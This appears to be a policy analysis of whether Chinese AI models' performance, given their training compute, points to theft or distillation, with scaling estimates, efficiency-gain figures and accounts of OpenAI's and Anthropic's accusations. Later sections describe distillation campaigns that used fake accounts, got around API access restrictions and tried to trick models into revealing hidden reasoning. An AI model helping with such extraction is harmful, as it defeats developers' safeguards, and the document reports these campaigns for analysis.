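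Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, found a similarly regular relationship with a different measure of capability, the length of software task that a model completes half the time. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose training compute spans about four orders of magnitude, compute explained 91% of the variation in the logarithm of task length when both families were given the same slope. Meta had trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, which is too little for the largest model. Correcting for this with the Chinchilla formula raised the figure to 95%. Compute predicts capability well when the training recipe stays the same, but this evidence covers only two families, and an analyst who suspects theft has to compare models with different recipes.

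The slope can be used to roughly check the most common suspicion, that Chinese models perform too close to American ones given the difference in compute. In early 2026 the best open models, most of them Chinese, were an average of 8 ECI points behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI. A developer with equally good methods would be that far behind if it had about a seventh of the leaders' training compute, or a fifth if the slope is 12 points. The United States also has about seven times as much total AI compute as China. National totals are only a loose guide to the compute used for any one model, but the shortage of chips would produce roughly this average lag without any theft. A case for theft therefore has to be based on particular models whose developers had much less than a seventh of the leaders' compute.

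### Measuring the gap for DeepSeek-R1

Epoch AI puts R1's training compute at 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP and its ECI at 139.3. For comparison, nine American models from December 2024 to April 2025 for which Epoch AI gives both numbers have a geometric mean training compute of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP and an average ECI of 133.2.

R1 is 6.1 points above that average. At 9.2 points per tenfold increase in compute, a typical model would need 10^(6.1 ÷ 9.2) = 4.6 times the average compute to match it, or 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. R1 used 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, so its performance gap is 16.

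The same calculation for the nine American models shows how much ordinary models vary. A value below 1 means the model did worse than expected from its compute.

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 3.8 × 10^26 | 137.2 | 0.1 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 | 0.2 |
| Grok-2 | xAI | 3.0 × 10^25 | 130.4 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 6.9 × 10^24 | 126.9 | 0.4 |
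| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 4.1 × 10^24 | 129.8 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 2.3 × 10^24 | 130.7 | 3.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 3.3 × 10^25 | 141.6 | 3.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 2.2 × 10^24 | 132.7 | 5.5 |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 9.3 × 10^23 | 130.8 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 3.4 × 10^24 | 136.5 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139.3 | 16 |

DeepSeek-V3 is only slightly more of an outlier than Microsoft's Phi-4, and DeepSeek-V3's ECI also covers an improved version from March 2025. Phi-4 has almost the same ECI as Grok-2, which took 32 times as much compute. However, Phi-4's ECI is unusually uncertain, and the bottom of its 90% range, 119.4, would make the model slightly worse than average for its compute.

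R1's gap is larger than that of any of the nine models, but the figure of 16 depends heavily on the assumed slope and on which models count as typical. With a slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, the gap falls to 11. Without GPT-4.5 and the two Grok models, which gained little from their compute, it would be about 6. Estimating the slope from the nine models themselves would give only about 3 points per tenfold increase and a gap of more than 200, which mainly shows that a handful of models with different recipes can't determine a slope.

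### Normal scatter

Ho and colleagues don't report how far models typically lie from their line. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the best evidence from a larger sample. It relates the training compute of 809 models to their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and estimates separate effects for release period and developer. On average, ten times the compute raised a score of 50% to about 69%.

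Even after these adjustments, among models from the ten best-known developers, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. If the spread is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the top tenth of models are at least 6.4 times as efficient as the median model. If it also follows a bell curve on that scale, about one model in 18 has a performance gap of ten or more, so a hundred releases would include five or six such models without anything unusual having happened. On a test of difficult mathematics problems, a model at the 90th percentile was 186 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

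These figures leave out lasting differences between developers, which add to the scatter. On average, Microsoft's models used compute 60.5 times as efficiently as small developers' models, and DeepSeek's only 2.3 times as efficiently. If unusual efficiency were good evidence of theft, Microsoft would be a much stronger suspect than DeepSeek. Mertens and colleagues suggest that a developer's advantage may come from good datasets, skilled engineering or "teacher models". Some of the normal scatter may therefore come from training on stronger models' answers, with or without permission.

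Someone who suspects theft can reply that most of the 809 models were far from the best of their time, and that getting near the top on little compute is harder. Mertens and colleagues' results give this some support. They attribute 80–90% of the best-scoring models' performance to compute, and they found the large efficiency gains mainly in smaller models. But their analysis of the frontier compares only two models, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. It shows how the leading developers reached their performance, but is weak evidence on whether a more efficient developer could have reached similar performance with a tenth of the compute.

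Leading developers can use very different amounts of compute to reach similar performance. According to Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. They warn that mistaking this difference for a month's technical progress would imply an improvement of 5^12, or about 240 million times, per year.

### What distorts the curve

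The training compute of the leading closed models is increasingly unknown. Epoch AI's data from May 2026 include an estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 but none for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch AI grades its figure for GPT-5 as "speculative", the least certain category. An analyst judging a 2026 Chinese model can therefore compare it mainly with other open models, many of them also Chinese. If most of their developers trained on American models' answers, the typical performance for a given amount of compute would already include the benefit, and none of the models would stand out.

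Reasoning models cause a different problem, because a curve based on training compute leaves out the compute they use to reason before answering. When a model has been tested on a benchmark in several settings, Ho and colleagues use its best score, which usually comes from the setting with the longest reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in capability, followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of other models. The evidence comes mostly from mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

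R1 has a higher ECI than GPT-4.5, which used 95 times as much training compute but is not a reasoning model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a fairer comparison because it is the only one of the nine models known for extended reasoning. Claude used about eight times as much compute as R1 and scored 2.3 points higher, though its extra compute alone should have put it more than 8 points ahead. That leaves R1 with a gap of about 5 points relative to Claude. Much of the original 16-point gap therefore reflects the shift to reasoning models, which OpenAI had introduced and several companies were adopting.

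Mixture-of-experts models can also look better than their compute suggests. Training compute depends on the active parameters, but a model can store knowledge in all its parameters. Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick both have 17 billion active parameters, but Scout has 109 billion in total and Maverick has 400 billion. Maverick scored 2.9 points higher with about half the training compute. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, so the pair illustrates the effect but doesn't prove it. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 use this design, and comparing them with models that use every parameter for each token would exaggerate their performance gaps.

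Finally, a developer can tune a model to popular benchmarks, for example by training it on many similar questions. Ho and colleagues looked for this by calculating capability twice, once from benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had published a result and once from benchmarks on which none had. Models scored an average of 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks on the original scale, or about 3 ECI points. A difference that size would double a model's apparent compute, but it was small enough to be due to chance. The test also averages over all models, so it can't rule out heavy tuning by one developer.

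### Testing Chinese models on unseen questions

Testing a model on questions its developer has never seen is a more direct check on tuning. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has evaluated several Chinese models on a mix of public tests and private ones held by CAISI or others. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro roughly matched American models that were only two months old.

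CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated Zhipu AI's model about equal to GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. Zhipu had placed the model's programming ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The table shows percentage scores from both evaluations.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics, public) | 97 | 99 | 90 | 100 |
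| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 90 | 91 | 87 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming, public) | 74 | 75 | 73 | 81 |
| PortBench (programming, private) | 44 | 42 | 41 | 78 |

In PortBench, a model rewrites a working program in another programming language, and hidden tests check the result. The Chinese models were 6 or 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public programming test and about 35 points behind on the private one. On private puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

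Tuning would produce this pattern, but so would a harder test. When every strong model scores above 90% on a public mathematics test, the test can't show much difference between the models. PortBench may also require skills that SWE-Bench Verified does not. OpenAI's small model, GPT-5.4 mini, has almost the same two programming scores as V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, so the drop isn't unique to Chinese developers.

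CAISI works for a government with a stake in the result, but it took sensible precautions. It chose its tests before seeing the scores, ran the models with the developers' recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA Diamond to check its setup.

The size of the performance gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. Placing V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier instead of two lowers its score by about 7 ECI points, at the pace of 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since September 2024. At a slope of 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, this reduces the compute a typical model would need to match V4 Pro by a factor of nearly six, and the performance gap shrinks by the same factor. An analyst who relied on DeepSeek's selection of tests could therefore find a large mismatch that mostly disappears on CAISI's tests. Still, V4 Pro matched GPT-5 and was the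 most capable Chinese model that CAISI had tested.

The public evidence is narrower for Kimi K3, the model that US officials accused Moonshot of building with restricted chips and a distilled Anthropic model. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested only its hacking skills in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On a set of 41 software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best models did so on about 20. K3 was therefore well behind the frontier in hacking, but a model that was excellent at everything else could get the same result if its developer had put little effort into this skill.

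## Efficiency gains as an innocent explanation

Training methods improve, so a developer that starts today can match last year's best model with less compute than the original took. A developer with few chips may produce a model that looks too good for its compute without having stolen anything. How much of a mismatch this can explain depends on how fast the compute requirement falls, and estimates range from a factor of under 2 to about 60 per year.

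### Catching up and moving ahead

On a graph of capability against training compute, a better method shifts the curve to the left, because the same capability now takes less compute. The compute efficiency gain is the size of that shift. If a capability took 10^25 FLOP with the old method and takes 2 × 10^24 with the new one, the gain is 5×. The developer can save the difference or use the full 10^25 FLOP to train a model that would have taken 5 × 10^25 with the old method.

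Catch-up gains are reductions in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. An analyst can observe them by listing the models that reached a given level and tracking how the least compute used to reach it fell over time. Frontier progress is the extra capability that leading developers get from better methods. It is harder to measure because the analyst has to guess how well last year's methods would have worked with this year's compute.

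Catching up is usually faster than leading. A follower knows the goal is reachable, often has some idea how the leader got there, and can train on text generated by stronger models. Suspicions of theft mostly concern followers, so the catch-up rate is the relevant one, but the best-known estimate of efficiency gains doesn't measure it.

### Estimates of the yearly gain

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given error in predicting text halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 3× a year. The paper fits a version of the Chinchilla formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with every weight and every training token counting for a fixed percentage more each year. The estimate is now historical, and it excludes post-training, which has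 since produced much of the progress.

Mertens and colleagues found a similar average rate on a test where post-training does help. Matching the performance of late 2024 with the methods of early 2023 would have taken 7.5 times as much compute, or about 3.5× a year. The models that used the least compute improved faster. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a low score on the same test fell 50-fold in at most 26 months, or at least 6× a year.

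The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. For each level of capability, the paper fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls 16× a year on the median line and about 60× a year on a weighted average of the lines. As a check, the paper compares two of Alibaba's Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one performed better with about a tenth of the training compute, a rate of 40× a year, though it had the advantage of reasoning before it answered.

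Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a lead author of the 3× study, now thinks the rate of efficiency gains is higher. In 2025, Ho and colleagues used the ECI to produce a central estimate of 6× a year, with a range of 1× to 50×. The range was wide largely because three families of Llama models gave different slopes for the curve. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho gives a best guess of 10× a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

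*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that the cost of running open models falls 3.2× per year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. This only weakly supports a training estimate of 3×, because a model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train.

### Why the rates are so uncertain

The 2024 study assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that this assumption can bias the estimated rate in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also train on the most data, improvements that came from methods are attributed to scale, and the estimate is too low. If good methods let a developer compete with less data, the estimate is too high. In Whitfill's simulations, the true gain was 45% a year, but the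 estimate was 16.5% in one case and 93% in the other.

Whitfill also found a sign that 3× a year is too high. In controlled experiments, extra training data reduces a model's error much faster than the 2024 study implies, with an exponent of 0.37 instead of about 0.04. On that basis, the study could have overstated the logarithmic growth rate about ninefold, and the yearly gain would be about 1.13× instead of 3×. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho concedes that the objection is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

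The catch-up estimates don't need that assumption, but each trend line depends on a handful of models. At one capability level, MIRI's method gives about 30,000× a year. The fall in required compute looks steeper if an early model used compute wastefully or if a later model's developer tuned it to the benchmarks. The one-off jump from reasoning models also raises the estimates. Epoch AI puts that jump at roughly tenfold on science and mathematics tests, equivalent to 3.2× a year over two years. Removing it would reduce an estimate of 16× a year to 5×, and one of 60× to 19×. Some of the low-compute models also learned from stronger models' answers, so anyone who uses the higher rates to clear a developer of distillation is partly assuming the conclusion.

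### How much compute a delay saves

A follower that matches a model m months later needs less compute by a factor of

(yearly gain)^(m ÷ 12).

| Yearly gain | 4 months behind | 7 months behind | 10 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.4× | 1.9× | 2.5× |
| 10× | 2.2× | 3.8× | 6.8× |
| 16× | 2.5× | 5.0× | 10× |
| 60× | 3.9× | 11× | 30× |

R1 followed o1 by about four months. Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models' hacking skills six to seven months behind in October 2026. The lag is longer on tests that developers can't easily tune for. *How far behind are open models* puts the best open models eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks.

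These rates can be used to compare the seven-month lag with America's roughly sevenfold lead in compute. Training compute for the largest models has grown about 5× a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the seven-month-old models that followers are matching took only about 40% as much compute as the leaders use now. A follower with a seventh of the leaders' current compute therefore has to save a factor of 2.7 in seven months, for which methods have to improve 5.6× a year. If the leaders' compute had not grown, the follower would have to save the full factor of seven, and methods would have to improve 28× a year, which is well above Ho's best guess but inside the interval. The leaders' runs have not always grown, but this comparison too suggests that ordinary progress would produce the average lag.

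R1 is harder to explain by efficiency gains over time. At 10× a year, the four months between o1 and R1 would reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 2.2. R1 used perhaps a tenth of o1's compute, which leaves a factor of 4.6 to explain. Normal variation between models could account for it. If o1 was typical for its date, the spread that Mertens and colleagues measured implies that about one model in seven would be at least 4.6 times as efficient as the typical model of its date.

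### Better data

A gain of 10× a year seems too large to come from changes in model design alone. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, would be about a million times as efficient. Yet both are Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and they differ mainly in details. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of the improvement came from the training text.

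Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured efficiency gains in pre-training. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public text collection, then trained small models with combinations of the two. At 10^19 FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Both changes together reduced it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 a year.

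Most of the newer collections are better selections from the same web pages. Anyone can download them, so a follower gets this gain almost free. A follower with money but few chips can also buy new material from companies such as Surge AI, whose revenue has passed $1 billion. But these experiments used less than a hundred-thousandth of V3's pre-training compute, and Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have enough capacity for poor text as well as good.

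Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a replica of GPT-2, gives another rough check. It matches the 2019 model on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 for the original. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* splits this 600-fold saving into 6× from cheaper hardware, 8× from better data, 5× from better learning methods and 2.5× from software that uses the chips more efficiently. The split is guesswork by an author with no experience of training such models. But the total saving without the hardware gains is 100× in seven years, or just under 2× a year, far below the catch-up estimates.

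### Gains that grow with scale

Some improvements save a larger share of compute the more a developer uses. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the compute needed to train Transformers and LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token after another. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformers to reach a fairly poor level of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better level.

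Gundlach and colleagues then tested the many smaller changes that developers have made to Transformers since 2017. Most saved less than a factor of two, the savings did not grow with scale, and they partly overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from the switch to Transformers, gives 21.7×, but the combined saving was 7.9×.

Extending the trends to the training compute of 2023 gives a total saving of about 3,360×. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the switch to Transformers and a correction that DeepMind published in 2022 with the Chinchilla model, which showed that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. The extrapolation is very long, so a small error in the measured trend would change the total a great deal. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, and V3 uses over a thousand times as many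 for each token.

If the result is roughly right, the historical rate of 3× a year partly measures growth in compute. A developer that switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only scaled up would seem to become more efficient relative to LSTMs every year without any new ideas. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research group Forethought, uses an earlier version of these figures and finds that with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, the halving time lengthens from about seven months to 13. A follower with a small budget therefore can't count on the full historical rate. The two big changes also don't explain why one recent model is more efficient than another, since leaders and followers had adopted both by 2024.

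### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek has described its methods in unusual detail. Three of them are often part of the innocent explanation for V3 and R1, but they save different resources.

A mixture-of-experts design reduces the arithmetic for each token by using only some of the model's parameters. V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token in training, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has fewer parameters but uses all of them for every token, takes 2,448 billion, according to Zhao and colleagues. The saving for equal quality is smaller than this tenfold difference suggests, and estimates of it vary. Gundlach and colleagues assume 2×. Forethought cites two studies, one that found 7× at 10^22 FLOP and another that found 20× at 10^20, and in both the gain grew with compute. The design could account for a large part of V3's performance advantage over models that use every parameter,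 but much less of any advantage over other mixture-of-experts models.

Training with 8-bit numbers makes operations faster without changing how many are needed, so a developer needs fewer chips or less time. In DeepSeek's tests on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit numbers. The speedup can help explain an apparent supply gap, but not a performance gap.

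Latent attention reduces the memory a model needs while generating text. A model stores a record of every earlier token, and in long texts this record can fill the chips' memory. DeepSeek-V3 uses latent attention to compress the record to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. This reduces the hardware needed to serve the model and to run reinforcement learning, in which the model has to generate many long attempts. Nobody seems to have converted the benefit into an equivalent amount of training compute.

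### Copying without stealing

Developers that are behind can learn from papers and rumours, and they can legally hire people who know what works. Researchers may take general know-how to a new employer but not the old employer's secrets, and the boundary between the two is often unclear. A competitor's release also helps, because a developer that knows a method exists can focus its experiments on finding it.

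AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows how much outsiders can achieve from a partial description. DeepMind had outlined the design but had not yet published the exact architecture or the training methods. Within seven months, a small academic team built RoseTTAFold, which scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2. The team could not have worked from DeepMind's full paper, which appeared on the same day as their own.

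Reasoning models spread even faster. Several developers followed o1 within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, so R1's four months were not exceptionally quick. But AlphaFold 2 is a better precedent for honest reproduction, because R1, one of the models that followed o1, is itself subject to accusations of distillation.

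Developers that pick up hints about a rival's methods still have to do their own research, as the large experiment budgets of MiniMax and Zhipu AI show. Even a developer that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a new model, and the rival would make further progress in that time.

### Why the leaders keep their advantage

Leading developers benefit from the same improvements. They can read DeepSeek's papers, examine its models, and hire its staff. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. Improvements whose benefits grow with scale help the leaders more. The leaders can also afford to test which ideas still work in large models. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but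 fail at large scale.

A shortage of chips can encourage invention. A company that can't outspend its rivals has more reason to try an unusual design such as latent attention, and a failed run costs it less than a leader's would, because the leader's runs are many times larger. But Transformers, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, which had plenty of compute. That record gives little reason to expect companies with less compute to be better at invention in general.

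A follower with a tenth of the leaders' compute and equally good methods should have a model about 9 ECI points behind theirs, or eight months at the recent pace of 14 points a year. To match the leaders' newest model, the follower would need methods ten times as efficient as theirs. If efficiency improves 10× a year, its methods would have to be a year ahead of the leaders', and if efficiency improves 3× a year, about two years ahead.

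Efficiency is a good explanation when a developer with a tenth of the compute matches a model that is eight months old, but a poor one when the model came out last month. DeepSeek V4 Pro could be either case, since it was eight months behind on CAISI's tests but only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose.

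## Training on a rival model's outputs

Ordinary progress in methods rarely lets a developer with a tenth of the compute match a model that came out last month. Distillation, or training on that model's answers, can bring the developer closer and so create a mismatch between its compute and its model's performance.

### Learning from text alone

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described the classic form of distillation in 2015. A large model, the teacher, reads a text and gives a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts a smaller model, the student, to give similar probabilities. For example, after "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 7% and Melbourne 2%. The student learns the right answer and which wrong answers are most plausible.

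OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models through an API, an interface that takes requests from a customer's software and returns text. In this case the text is "Canberra", and the student model learns to predict that word. Asking the same question hundreds of times would roughly reveal the probabilities, but at hundreds of times the price. Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that APIs don't return the information classic distillation needs. He prefers to call the text-only version synthetic data.

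CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes four uses of a rival's model in training:

- Synthetic data: the rival's model writes problems, solutions and examples of tasks, and the student learns to imitate them.
- Reasoning traces: the student imitates the steps that led to an answer as well as the answer. Many American developers hide these steps, so some distillers try to trick the model into writing them out.
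- Data cleaning: the rival's model removes duplicates, errors and poor text from a collection that the developer already has.
- Grading: the rival's model scores the student's attempts during reinforcement learning.

A rival's model can be used for cleaning and grading without putting any of its sentences into the student's training data, so searching the student's answers for the rival model's phrases could miss this use. Lambert thinks most distillation is fairly mundane work of this kind, in which a model processes a lot of text to produce a little good training data.

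### Why copying answers saves compute

Finding a good answer to a hard problem takes far more computation than learning from one. Suppose a student model solves a problem once in 50 attempts and generates 10,000 tokens per attempt. In reinforcement learning, it has to generate about 500,000 tokens to get one correct solution. If a rival's model solves the same problem half the time, the developer needs about 20,000 tokens, which the rival's chips generate. The rival has already run the long series of attempts that made its model good at such problems.

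Imitation itself is cheap. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1. For a student with 32 billion parameters, the 6ND rule gives

6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP,

or about one five-thousandth of R1's training compute. This leaves out the student's own pre-training, which takes far more compute and which the student needs before it can make use of the answers.

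### Measured gains

DeepSeek tested the method by training several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on answers from its own model, R1. The table shows percentage scores on competition mathematics (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
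| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Anson Ho of Epoch AI calculates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given score by several times on GPQA and by orders of magnitude on MATH. These results differ so much that neither is a good guide to how much compute distillation saves in general.

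There is less evidence from a wider range of tests. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while using a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. He also considers OpenAI's "mini" models, which were distilled from larger ones and plausibly have several times fewer parameters. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the small models do much worse on some other tests.

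Ho tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by several times but doesn't close it. If "several" means three to five, the reduction is equivalent to about 4 to 6 ECI points, or four to five months of progress at the recent pace. That could explain the remaining factor of 4.6 between R1 and o1, but so could normal variation, so R1's efficiency alone isn't enough to show that DeepSeek used distillation.

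Directly measuring how much a rival's answers improved a model would require training the model twice, once with those answers and once without. CNAS puts the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, and outsiders don't have the data.

### What distillation can't do

Small student models lose much of their teacher's ability. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model still scores 84% on MATH, but on GPQA it is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Even the 32-billion-parameter student is 9 points behind R1 on GPQA. It has nearly as many active parameters as R1 but only about a twentieth as many in total, so it has less room to store knowledge. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.

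Student models may also look better on benchmarks than they are in general, because the developer can choose to copy the skills that popular tests measure. OpenAI's mini models, for example, often do worse on questions that depend on remembering facts.

Reinforcement learning is a bigger obstacle. Lambert notes that generating the student model's own attempts takes most of the compute. A rival's model can only grade these attempts, so a developer with few chips still has to run large-scale reinforcement learning itself. Lambert takes the Chinese developers' published research as clear evidence that they do this well.

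A developer also needs access to a model to distill it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported no attempts to distill the company's Mythos models, which aren't offered to the general public. If the leading developers keep their best models private, other developers will have to distill weaker ones.

A student model can outperform its teacher, though. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Claude Opus, and he attributes much of this to distillation from Opus inside the company. Training on some teachers' answers can also make a student worse, for reasons that researchers don't fully understand.

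### OpenAI's and Anthropic's accusations

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused it of extracting the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's model. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers had seen people with alleged links to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. OpenAI told a House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs and found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

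Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek (150,000), Moonshot (3.4 million) and MiniMax (13 million). DeepSeek had sought reasoning, grading, and politically acceptable answers to sensitive questions. Moonshot and MiniMax had focused on programming and on agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks.

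Anthropic relied on its own account records, which led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so a surprisingly good model can't have prompted that suspicion. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

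Outsiders can't inspect these records, and Anthropic has a stake in the outcome because it supports export controls. In the same announcement, it argued that Chinese developers' rapid progress doesn't show that the controls are failing, because much of that progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. The records are good evidence that the companies collected Claude's answers, but they don't show how much those answers improved the companies' models.

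### How much the campaigns mattered

Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together obtained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, because Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of examples for imitation. The total depends on the assumed length of each exchange, and at 2,000 tokens it would be about 33 billion.

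Even so, Lambert doubts that distillation was crucial to the Chinese developers' post-training, or that anyone could easily measure its effect on how far they lag behind. He calls DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. By his assumption, they contained 1.5 billion to 3.75 billion tokens, which is close to the 4 billion that Ho considers enough to distill R1. But some of DeepSeek's requests concerned censorship, and many of the rest may have been small experiments, so the comparison probably overstates their value.

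The answers were valuable mainly because only Claude could produce them, and the compute used to write them mattered little. If Claude had 100 billion active parameters, writing 400 billion tokens would take about 8 × 10^22 operations, or 2% of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training compute. Chinese developers could have done that much computation themselves.

CNAS argues that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would not keep training on rivals' outputs unless it was worthwhile. That is probably right, but even a modest improvement could justify the expense. On Lambert's assumptions, MiniMax could have collected up to 325 billion tokens. At $15 per million tokens, the price of output from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, these would cost about $5 million, or 3–4% of the company's R&D compute spending in the year to September 2025.

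ByteDance offers a partial comparison. In 2023, its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted that progress would be slower (Stan 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). ByteDance evidently expected the ban to slow its progress, but that doesn't show how large the effect was.

### Later cases in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reported. By September, Anthropic's count had reached 151 million exchanges. The table gives Anthropic's September figures, with a daily average because the periods differ in length.

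| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu AI | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

In those two weeks of July, DeepSeek made 80 times as many exchanges as in Anthropic's February count. Lambert's judgment that DeepSeek's use was negligible therefore doesn't apply to the later campaign. But DeepSeek had released V4 in April, so the July exchanges can't explain how well V4 performed at release.

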